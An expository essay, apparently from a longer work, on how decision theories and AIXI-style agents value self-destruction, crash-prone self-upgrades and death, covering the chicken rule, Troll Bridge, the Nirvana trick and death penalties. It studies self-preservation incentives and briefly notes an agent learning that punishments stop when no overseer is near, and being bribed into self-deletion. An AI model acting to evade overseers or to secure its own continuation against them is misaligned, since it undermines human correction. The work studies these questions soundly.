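Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, and one way to calculate this does not use the probability that the agent will take the act. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a robot that simulates its environment once for each possible action, replacing the output signal of its decision-making component with that action. If action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, the simulations return 20 and 15, whatever the robot expects to do. For Wipe, the simulation returns B. Wipe deletes the component afterward, but this does not change the result because the simulation only needs the signal.

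This requires cleanly separating the decision component from everything else. If the world contains copies of the agent, or people who have read its code, it isn't clear which of them should change along with the signal. If the agent's code logically determines its choice, the altered scenario couldn't have happened. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles and argue that an agent embedded in its environment needs a theory of them.

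Another repair is to keep the evidential formula but stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. In the 1950s, Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi developed theories that take conditional probability as basic, an idea Alan Hájek defends in "What Conditional Probability Could Not Be" (2003). If someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random, the probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero, but the probability that it is in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, is plainly one half. Similarly, an agent could be certain that it won't choose Wipe and still hold that, given Wipe, somebody will make B units.

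This makes the value of Wipe defined but doesn't determine it. The usual link between the two kinds of probability is P(o and a) = P(o | a) × P(a). When P(a) is zero, this becomes 0 = P(o | a) × 0, which is true for any value of P(o | a). The agent can set it to 1 because the other party keeps its promises, or to 0 because only a malfunctioning agent would wipe itself and nobody pays a malfunctioning agent. The agent needs some other basis for choosing between these values, and the natural candidate is a causal model of the deal. The repair also fails when the agent counts the act as a logical contradiction, because in Popper's system every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction, which brings back the conditional that holds for every X.

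### Making every act possible

One could instead ensure that no act ever has probability zero. Perhaps none does, since a real machine can't be certain about its hardware. *Embedded Agency* objects with the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would then be evidence that it had gone insane, which would bring further harm. If the agent goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right. The value of Wipe would have the same defect, because it would reflect what happens when broken agents wipe themselves.

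Random exploration makes the agent take each act now and then so that experience can correct its estimates, but an agent that takes a fatal act has no later experience to learn from. Suppose an agent explores on 1 percent of its steps, picking evenly among Keep, Upgrade and Wipe. Exploration leads it to choose Wipe, and so delete itself, with probability 1/300 at each step, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without doing so is about 3.5 percent. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that if there were a button that destroyed the world, an agent with forced exploration would eventually press it. He would rather have the agent experiment only when it judges the information worth the risk. Guaranteeing that such an agent learns well would need an assumption about traps, for example that the agent knows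 no action is catastrophic.

Exploration can also mislead an agent even when it works as intended. In another case from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that explores at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that would happen only through random exploration, but would never hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. The agent would conclude from its random thefts that stealing is profitable, even though a policy of stealing would keep it from being hired.

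Agents that reason by proof have a counterpart to exploration called the chicken rule. If such an agent proves that it won't take an act, it immediately takes that act. The rule is meant never to fire. If there were a proof that the agent won't take some act, the agent would find the proof and take the act, making the proof's conclusion false. So as long as the agent's logic is sound, no such proof exists, which blocks the spurious argument in the five-and-ten problem.

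Applied to Wipe, the rule tells the agent to delete itself as soon as it proves that it won't. The agent's survival then depends on its logic being sound and its proof checker having no bugs. A designer would like to prove that the agent never chooses Wipe, but if the agent could find that proof too, it would choose Wipe and make the theorem false. So the designer has to work in a stronger system than the agent's, such as one that assumes the agent's logic is consistent.

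*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, connects the chicken rule to random exploration through two intermediate rules. The first requires the agent to take any act to which it assigns probability zero, and the second requires it to take any act whose probability is below some small ε. The second rule is clearly dangerous, because an agent that is 99.99 percent sure it won't wipe itself may have to do so. It can avoid triggering the rule by keeping the probability of Wipe at ε or above, but if its beliefs about itself are accurate, it will then wipe itself about that often.

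### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has another failure that doesn't depend on the agent taking the act. In the Troll Bridge decision problem, an agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay put for 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10.

The version with probabilities is more damaging. The agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two acts tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and it can reason as follows.

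Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross anyway. I can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, because I would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. So I must have crossed under the zero-probability rule, which makes the troll blow up the bridge. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, crossing leads to −10.

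The agent stays, certain that the bridge would have exploded. Its certainty doesn't depend on how likely it thinks a fault in its own logic is, or on how bad the explosion would be. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still give up the 10. Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. According to *Troll Bridge*, even an agent that learns probabilities for mathematical statements may cross safely for a long while, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

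A commenter on the post thought that an agent which needs a proof before it acts is reasonable to stay. Such an agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe, which would amount to proving its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. The reply compares this reasoning to a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would botch the moves that follow. The player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is foolish. The commenter may be right about the agent that demands proof. But an agent that uses probabilities is supposed to be able to take a calculated risk, and this one rejects crossing without calculating the risk.

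Upgrade could have the same structure. If the new code crashed only when the agent installed it under the chicken rule, the agent would refuse an improvement with almost no downside and be certain that it was fatal. It would behave like an agent that excludes risky modifications, but its reason for refusing would be false.

With the causal repair, the agent can cross the bridge. Its estimate of what would happen if it crossed doesn't have to follow from what it can prove, so the estimate can stay high even under the supposition that crossing is provably bad. If it does, the agent still crosses under that supposition, for a good reason, and the troll does nothing, so the argument never gets to the step that uses Löb's theorem.

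The same freedom is a hazard when an act really is fatal. The most permissive theory that Demski considers requires only that such estimates turn out to be correct if the agent takes the act. An agent can test an estimate about crossing by crossing, but it can't usefully test an estimate about Wipe. Because its estimates needn't be consistent with proofs, even a sound proof that an upgrade is fatal might not stop it.

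Demski rejects the permissive theory for another reason. He argues that if an agent's causal estimates differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. He wants the two to agree in every situation the agent actually meets and to differ only inside suppositions like the one above, though he says he hasn't yet constructed a theory that achieves this. His argument is hard to apply to an act with probability zero. The ratio gives no conditional estimate for such an act, so the causal estimate has nothing to match, and the agent expects any bet that depends on the act to be called off.

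### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents that can't model their whole environment, gives impossible histories an extreme value. When an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for assigning a probability, it keeps a set of possibilities and judges each policy by the worst of them.

Newcomb's problem shows how the trick works. A predictor has put money in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box and leave a second, open one. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the closed box holds $10 or nothing and the open box always holds $1. The modeller writes down an environment for each possible prediction and adds a rule that if the agent does something other than what was predicted in that environment, the history ends in "Nirvana", which counts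 as infinite reward.

If the agent takes one box, the environment that predicted one box gives 10 and the other gives infinity, so the worst case is 10. If it takes both, the environment that predicted both gives 1 and the other gives infinity, so the worst case is 1. The agent therefore takes one box. Infinity is the minimum only when there is no other value, so histories that contradict themselves do not affect the evaluation. The same method gives Wipe a value of B even if the agent never wipes itself, because each policy is evaluated only in environments that predicted it.

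A maximiser ignores an option worth minus infinity, just as a search for the smallest value ignores plus infinity. Ignoring the histories that Nirvana marks does no harm because they can't happen, but self-destruction can. If a modeller gave infinite reward to self-destruction, a worst-case agent would disregard every environment in which its policy was fatal. Assigning minus infinity to contradictions doesn't work for such an agent either, because every policy would then have a worst case of minus infinity and the agent couldn't rank them.

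The trick also requires that every policy have at least one environment in which it does not lead to Nirvana. Suppose a designer, confident that the agent will never wipe itself, includes only environments that predict Keep or Upgrade. Wipe then contradicts all of them, so its worst-case reward is infinite and the agent deletes itself. An agent for which the value of Wipe was simply undefined would not have chosen it.

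Some versions replace infinity with the maximum reward at every later step. This makes the mathematics cleaner, but a discounted finite reward may be too small to rule out a wrong prediction about a distant or very unlikely situation. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* builds its models from "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one.

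Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles Newcomb's problem more directly by letting the set of possibilities depend on its policy. It takes one box when the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, which is optimal for these payoffs.

They also tested worst-case reasoning on a choice between two levers, one yielding 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever occasionally loses 1,000 units. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the catastrophe rate was 0.65 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that believed only 1 percent were risky, and 0.04 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its caution left it a median of 39.6 units short of the best possible policy, against 0.4 for a Bayesian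 agent with accurate beliefs. Because the catastrophe is a large finite loss, the experiment tests the penalty treatment, rather than exclusion, under worst-case reasoning.

### Whether an agent should predict its own choice

Some philosophers would say the trouble began when the agent assigned a probability to its own act. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. On his view, an agent that is choosing has to treat each option as something it might do. If it is certain that it won't wipe itself, Wipe isn't one of its options. And if it is certain that it will choose rationally, its only options are the rational ones, so there is nothing for a theory of rational choice to rule out. Wolfgang Spohn likewise argued in 1977 that a decision model should not assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between.

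One argument for this view is that an agent offered a bet that it will choose Keep can win by choosing Keep, so the odds it accepts reflect what it stands to gain rather than what it believes. In a 2002 reply to Levi, James Joyce defended act probabilities, treating an agent's beliefs about its own choice as unusual because they can help to make themselves true. Hájek's "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016) rebuts several of the main arguments on Levi's side. The betting argument seems weak, since it shows only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief. Levi's point about the menu, illustrated by the table above, is harder to dismiss. But values are missing from the table only where the agent is certain it will not take an option. An agent that gives Wipe a probability of 0.001 can still compare it with Keep.

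A complete ban on self-prediction would also be dangerous. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment and plans all its future actions without predicting any of them. He imagines it running a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms, because it would plan to behave properly each time it went in. Levi could reply that his thesis concerns only the choice an agent is making now and allows it to predict its later ones, which AIXI can't do.

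Wyeth's alternative is an evidential agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations and plans one step ahead. It needs a reflective oracle to predict itself. This is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. No ordinary computer could run one exactly, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a program can approximate some reflective oracles by continually improving its answers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach, using a universal predictor that can model universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

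Wyeth's agent never divides by zero, because its predictor gives every finite history of actions and observations a probability above zero. This holds even if the agent reads its own source code. The agent can still choose badly because it doesn't trust itself. In Wyeth's "Sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Because it isn't certain that it will swim, it may never jump in and find out. An agent that planned the whole route would jump, but it would also keep going back into the radioactive room. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices acts almost optimally. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

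He also leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of an act very close to zero. Wipe is an extreme case because the agent has no record of the results before it wipes itself and won't be there to learn from them afterward. The agent can divide by the tiny probability, but the answer will depend almost entirely on its initial beliefs.

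## Death as missing probability

McFadzean deliberately leaves self-destruction without a value. Death also had no explicit value in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, but only because nobody had assigned one. Researchers later worked out how the agent would treat death. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It maximises its expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards.

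AIXI starts with no information about which environment it is in, so it assigns a weight to every environment that a program could simulate. The starting weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments get more weight. As percepts arrive, AIXI shifts weight toward the environments that predicted them. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about.

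### Probabilities that fall short of one

Some of these programs produce percepts for a while and then loop forever without producing another. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI can't exclude such programs, because no algorithm can tell in general which ones will get stuck.

Suppose that programs with half of the total weight predict a reward of 10 at the next step, programs with 0.3 of the weight predict a reward of 4, and programs with the remaining 0.2 never produce another percept. The probabilities of the possible percepts then add up to only 0.8. An assignment like this is a semimeasure. It gives every finite sequence x a number ν(x), the probability that the whole sequence begins with x, and it has to satisfy only

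ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa),

where the sum runs over the symbols a that could come next. An ordinary probability distribution requires the two sides to be equal.

Weighting the predicted rewards by their probabilities gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2, which leaves out the missing 0.2 of probability. Someone has to decide what value to give it. One option is to ignore the programs that stopped and scale up the other probabilities so they sum to one, which gives 6.2 / 0.8 = 7.75. Theorists call this Solomonoff normalisation, after Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI builds on.

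The decision can determine what the agent does. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always yields a reward of 1. Action 2 yields 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). These weights add up to 1, so always taking action 1 is worth exactly 1.

The value of always taking action 2 depends on how value is defined. The older, "iterative" definition adds up the rewards over histories that reach some step m and then lets m grow without limit. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this conditions on surviving forever. The agent reaches step m with probability 2^(−m), which approaches 0 as m grows, so the policy's value is 0, as if dying cancelled all the rewards the agent had already received.

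A "recursive" definition counts the rewards that arrive before the end. The first reward has probability 1/2 and weight 1/2, the second has probability 1/4 and weight 1/4, and so on, so the policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Leike and Hutter favour this definition because it makes a nearly optimal AIXI limit computable. A program could keep revising its answer and eventually get arbitrarily close to the right one, although it could never determine when it had done so. Under the iterative definition, with discounting over an unlimited future, a nearly optimal AIXI is not limit computable.

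### Death with a reward of zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the chance of death. An agent dies at a given step if the environment returns no percept. The agent's policy needs a history that ends in a percept, so without a new percept the agent can't act again. After history h and action a, the chance of death is

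L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | ha),

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e. In the example above it is 0.2.

Modellers more often represent death as an absorbing state, which the agent can enter but never leave. Martin and colleagues show that the two definitions agree if the reward in that state is zero. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second environment with one additional percept, the death percept. It occurs with the probability that was missing, so the probabilities in the second environment add up to one. Once the death percept occurs, it repeats forever, always with a reward of 0.

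They then prove that every policy has the same value in both environments. The proof splits the expected reward in the twin into two parts. Histories without the death percept have the same probabilities and rewards as in the original environment, and steps with the death percept add nothing because their reward is zero.

An agent whose designer never gave death a value behaves as if death had a value of 0, so leaving out a utility doesn't by itself exclude any option. If the fatal crash in Upgrade is treated as missing probability, Upgrade is still worth 19.98.

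AIXI values Wipe differently because it counts only the rewards it receives, and it receives none of the B units that somebody else makes after its deletion. Wipe is therefore worth 0 to AIXI for every value of B, while Keep is worth 10. AIXI's refusal to choose Wipe depends on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale, even though it looks like the refusal a designer would want.

### Subtracting one from every reward

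Suppose an agent has ten steps left, each with a reward of 0.4, and no discounting. Living through them is worth 4 and dying now is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each step yields −0.6 and living through all ten is worth −6. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that knows its true environment. If no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

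In ordinary reinforcement learning, the shift would make no difference. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the number of remaining steps to a policy's value. If every policy lasts equally long, all their values change by the same amount and their order stays the same. But when some policies end early, their values include the constant fewer times. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the surviving agent's total by 10 and leaves the dying agent's total unchanged. The designer shifted every reward except the one for death, because it was a default that didn't appear in the list of rewards.

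| | Live ten steps | Die now | Die now, with an explicit death reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting 1 | −6 | 0 | −10 |

The last column shows the remedy, which is for the designer to model death as an explicit state with a reward of 0 at each of the ten steps. The shift then changes each of those rewards to −1, and the agent still prefers to live. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number is harmless even without this remedy, since zero times any number is zero.

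Shifting the rewards can change the agent's choice even if they all stay positive. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only death that is certain. In the perilous environment, the agent prefers always playing safe, which is worth 1, to always taking the risk, which is worth 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves 0.4 for the safe action and 1.4 for the risky one. Always playing safe is then worth 0.4 and always taking the risk is worth 1.4 × 1/3, or about 0.47, so the agent switches to the risky action, which kills it half the time.

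Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a designer could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to do so, rather than improving itself without limit. Other tripwires rely on an explicit condition that a clever agent might get around, but this one needs no such condition because the agent prefers death. They acknowledge that a death-seeking agent is dangerous in itself, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. The tripwire also seems fragile, since someone could remove it by accident by rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. Designers who want an agent to have a particular attitude to death would do better to choose the value of death deliberately, as the penalty treatment does.

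### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but its own death is the one event it can't learn from. Normalisation gives every risky environment a safe counterpart, which predicts the same percepts with the same relative probabilities but never kills the agent. If the risky environment kills the agent with probability p at some step, surviving that step multiplies the odds of the risky environment against its safe counterpart by 1 − p. No percept can raise those odds, because the two environments differ only in the probability that a percept arrives at all.

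Suppose an agent initially gives equal credence to a world with a 1 percent risk of death per step and to an otherwise identical world without that risk. After it survives 100 steps, the odds of the risky world to the safe one are 0.99^100 to 1, or about 0.37 to 1, so it gives the risky world a probability of 27 percent. After 500 steps, it gives the risky world less than 1 percent. If it does live in the risky world, its chance of dying at the next step is still 1 percent.

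Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the history it lives through, whatever the true chance is. They attribute this to an observation selection effect, because the agent observes only histories in which it has survived. With a constant 1 percent risk of death per step, almost every agent dies long before its estimate gets close to the theorem's limit, so the figures for 100 and 500 steps are more informative.

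They call the result counterintuitive, but each update is correct. If half of a large group of such agents start in the risky world, 27 percent of those still alive after 100 steps are in it. But an agent that starts out too confident will never discover its mistake. The updating also weakens a finite penalty for death, since the agent multiplies the penalty by its shrinking estimate of the risk.

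The agent's confidence doesn't necessarily extend to things it has never tried. Suppose one action is always safe and another takes the agent off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so an environment where jumping is fatal and an otherwise identical one where it is safe predict exactly the same percepts. Those percepts give AIXI no reason to change its initial belief that jumping might be fatal. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. More generally, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but usually not the value of those it doesn't take.

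An agent that has always refused upgrades keeps its initial estimate of how dangerous they are. If each upgrade carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, an agent that has survived 1,000 of them has cut its odds on the hypothesis that they are risky to about 37 percent of their initial value. Surviving makes the agent more willing to take further risks, although it never sees the agents that took the same risks and died.

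### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. Wyeth doubts that it does, because either can occur without the other. A program can get stuck after a history that contains no danger, so that the model has broken down but the agent is fine. An agent can also expect its body to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end, for example if it predicts that its camera picture will go permanently black and its actions will stop having any effect.

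They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A standard way to represent ignorance is a credal set, which contains every probability distribution compatible with what the agent knows. For a semimeasure ν, the set contains every ordinary distribution p such that p(A) ≥ ν(A) for each event A. In the example, p must give at least 0.5 to the reward of 10 and at least 0.3 to the reward of 4. It can divide the remaining 0.2 among the possible rewards in any way.

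The agent then needs a way to turn a whole set of distributions into one number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which works upward from zero and counts each level b in proportion to the probability that the value is at least b. For a function f that is never negative,

Choquet integral of f = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 4 and 10. The probability of a reward of at least b is 0.8 for b up to 4, and 0.5 for b between 4 and 10. The integral is therefore 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.2. This equals the ordinary expectation under the worst distribution in the credal set, which assigns all of the missing 0.2 to the reward of 0.

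If the lowest possible reward is 4 rather than 0, the agent is certain to get at least 4. The integral becomes 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7, which is the expected reward if all of the missing 0.2 goes to the reward of 4. When values are bounded, the Choquet integral for a semimeasure like AIXI's always equals the lowest expectation in the credal set. An agent that maximises this integral follows the same kind of worst-case rule as the infra-Bayesian agents.

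Wyeth and Hutter prove that this recovers the recursive value function if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation of any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which, like death, adds nothing. If 0 isn't a possible reward, the two readings can lead to different choices. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so an agent that keeps taking action 2 gets at least 1 at every step. It gets an extra 1 whenever the reward of 2 arrives, which adds 1/3.

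| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only histories that never end | 1 | 0 |
| Death, keeping earlier rewards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The worst-case agent takes the action it would avoid under the death reading, because it is pessimistic only about which of the possible rewards it will receive, and all of them are good. If the environment kills the agent half the time, taking that action is a serious mistake.

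The reward shift does not change how the worst-case rule ranks policies, however. Every distribution in the credal set sums to one, so adding a constant to every reward changes each policy's worst case by the same amount. In the ten-step example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. Before the shift, losing all predictions is worth 0, the lowest possible total, and carrying on is worth 4. After the shift, the values are −10 and −6. An agent using this rule never strictly prefers an action after which its predictions are certain to fail, because the rule gives that action the lowest possible total.

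The designer still sets the value of the missing probability, but now by choosing the lowest reward on the list. Adding a possible reward of −1,000 that never occurs would make the agent extremely averse to any gap in its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter also show that every value calculated this way is an ordinary expected utility in which a history that ends gets the utility of its worst continuation. Someone who prefers to interpret the missing probability as death could assign that utility to death and get an agent that behaves identically.

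Under the death reading, a designer can give any value to a history that ends, including a high value for stopping once a task is complete. No worst-case rule produces that preference, because such a rule gives the ending the value of the worst continuation. The death reading is therefore more useful to a designer who wants an agent to be content with stopping at the right moment.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded form of normalisation instead. Some evidence favours normalisation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers a variant of AIXI that uses a single distribution to predict both its own actions and its percepts. In an environment that only repeats each action back to the agent, the unnormalised variant can fail to learn this pattern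 if an adversary picks the actions, though nobody has shown that the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. The normalised variant learns any deterministic environment, even against an adversary.

Normalisation is still a poor way to handle real danger, because it leaves out the crash in Upgrade. The agent could take the crash into account only through programs that predict low-reward percepts after it.

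### What the agent can compute

Most of Wyeth and Hutter's paper is about giving AIXI goals other than reward. They let it maximise a utility function over entire histories, so they need to assign a value to histories that end. Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose the agent can act once, earning 1 − 1/t units if it acts at step t, with no penalty for waiting. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. To rule out such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that the very distant future makes very little difference to utility.

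Whether the missing probability is interpreted as death or ignorance also affects whether a program can approximate the agent's values. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising series of estimates that converges on it. The probabilities that AIXI gives to percepts are lower semicomputable because running its hypotheses for longer can reveal new output but can't remove earlier output. The estimate of the missing probability therefore falls as more hypotheses turn out to produce further output.

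The worst-case rule avoids this problem. It values a history that seems to have ended as its worst continuation, so finding out that the history continues can raise the estimate but never lower it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the value of a policy is lower semicomputable in this way if the utility function is nonnegative and both it and the probabilities of the policy's histories are lower semicomputable. The value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable.

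If missing probability is interpreted as death and rewards can be negative, the value of a history can fail to be lower semicomputable, because finding out that a program continues may reveal more losses and so lower the value. The worst-case rule keeps this property, but the advantage is small in practice, since a lower semicomputable value comes with no indication of how close the current estimate is.

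### The anvil problem

An older worry is that AIXI can't represent its own destruction. According to *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI's formula assumes that it will keep choosing the best action at every later step, whatever happens to the machine that runs it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating them.

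Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, presents the worry as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI. The defender first proposes training AIXI by punishing it a little each time it gets close to a cliff. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may leave out unfamiliar dangers. It would also notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the punishment button. And if it suspected a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, it might jump to find out.

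The defender then proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI could predict the end of its percepts. Bensinger doubts that AIXI would ever assign them much probability, because the simplest program that fits a long history of uninterrupted percepts is one that continues. Someone who had been burned and cut several times while making toast still wouldn't conclude that the next attempt would end the universe.

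The later papers answer part of this. As Wyeth noted in a comment on Bensinger's post, AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that stop producing percepts, so AIXI can assign some probability to its percepts ending. The equivalence theorem in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows that the agent doesn't need a concept of death. If it predicts that a falling anvil will leave it with a black picture and a reward of 0 forever, it will avoid the anvil just as it would avoid an end to its percepts.

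AIXI might not make that prediction before it was too late. Watching an anvil crush another machine wouldn't be enough, because the same things happen to other machines in a risky environment and its safe twin. The cliff example shows that AIXI can correctly keep expecting harm from something it has never tried, but only if its initial weights lead it to expect that harm. Commenters on Bensinger's post disagreed about whether they would. One argued that a program in which AIXI keeps perceiving normally after being smashed is more complicated, because it must make a special exception for one piece of matter. Another replied that every program has to single out that piece of matter anyway, since AIXI's percepts come from it. Neither side proved its case, and the answer may depend on the programming language used to measure complexity.

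Wyeth reports in another comment on the post that Hutter doesn't expect the problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its own body act and form a model of its hardware, much as people do when they see their own hand writing. This seems plausible for damage the agent can learn from, such as a broken arm, but it is less reassuring when the first mistake is fatal.

*Anvil Problem* mentions a possible repair that changes how AIXI interprets past actions it wouldn't have chosen. Suppose engineers interfere with AIXI's hardware and its arm moves in a way it didn't intend. Standard AIXI treats the movement as its own action. The revised agent works out what it would have done and compares that with what its camera shows. It can then learn that tampering with a certain piece of hardware changes what its body does, and infer that crushing the hardware would be worse. The repair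 requires engineers to interfere harmlessly first, and the agent still can't represent its choices as the output of that hardware.

Even an agent that correctly predicts the end of its percepts has a limited picture of its own death. Replying to a comment on his post, Bensinger observed that a halting program describes everything ending, including AIXI, rather than a world that carries on without it. That is enough for an agent that cares only about its own rewards, but an agent that cares about the B units made after its deletion would need a utility function like Hibbard's, which applies to a model of the world, to evaluate Wipe.

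AIXI also can't include itself among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't in the class the first one considers. Giving the agent's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle fixes this, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls the resulting agent an excellent approach. But that agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has no obvious reason to accept even a small risk of a fatal crash to install faster code.

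## Finite, infinite and lexical penalties

AIXI assigns its own death a value of 0 by default. A designer can instead set a finite or infinite penalty for self-destruction, or a lexical one, which ranks survival above everything else so that no amount of utility makes up for losing it. An agent choosing among Keep, Upgrade and Wipe behaves differently under each penalty.

### The break-even value of a crash

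If the one-in-a-thousand crash has utility c, Upgrade is worth 19.98 + 0.001 × c, while Keep is worth 10. The two are equal when

c = (10 − 19.98) / 0.001 = −9,980.

The agent upgrades if the crash's utility is above −9,980 and refuses if it is below. A crash that produces nothing has a utility of 0 before any penalty, so the break-even penalty D is 9,980.

The same equation, solved for the probability, gives the largest crash risk the agent will run to raise its output from 10 units to 20:

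p = 10 / (20 + D).

With no penalty, the agent accepts a crash risk of up to one half. A penalty of 980 lowers the limit to 1 in 100, and a penalty of 999,980 lowers it to 1 in 100,000. The limit also depends on what the agent stands to gain. If the upgrade yielded 2,000 units instead of 20, an agent with a penalty of 9,980 would accept a crash risk of about one in six. So a designer who picks D with modest upgrades in mind may find that the agent accepts a much larger risk for a much more valuable one.

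Trade-offs like these follow from an axiom of expected utility theory called continuity. In the version of the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the 1940s, an agent has preferences over gambles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, be as good to the agent as B for certain. Here A is 20 units, B is 10 units and C is the crash, and the gamble is an upgrade with a crash probability of 10/(20 + D). Together with the other axioms, continuity guarantees that every outcome has a finite utility. An agent that refuses to risk a crash, however small the probability, violates continuity.

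People cross busy roads to save small sums on groceries, even though crossing carries some chance of being killed. They seem to treat death as extremely bad, not infinitely bad. This counts against the objection that the axiom is absurd when C is death because nobody would risk their life for a penny. But it doesn't show that a designer must give a program the same attitude to death.

### Bribes and ceilings

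Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 5,000. Upgrade is then worth 19.98 − 5 = 14.98, so the agent accepts it, which seems sensible. But the agent will also delete itself for anyone who credibly offers more than 5,014.98 units.

The offer doesn't have to be very credible. Suppose a stranger promises a trillion units in return for deletion, and the agent gives the promise a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The expected payment is a million units, so Wipe is worth 995,000 after the penalty. The agent deletes itself even though it is almost certain that the stranger is lying. Philosophers call this kind of offer Pascal's mugging. The stranger can always promise more, so the agent is safe only if the probability it assigns to the promise falls at least as fast as the promised payment grows.

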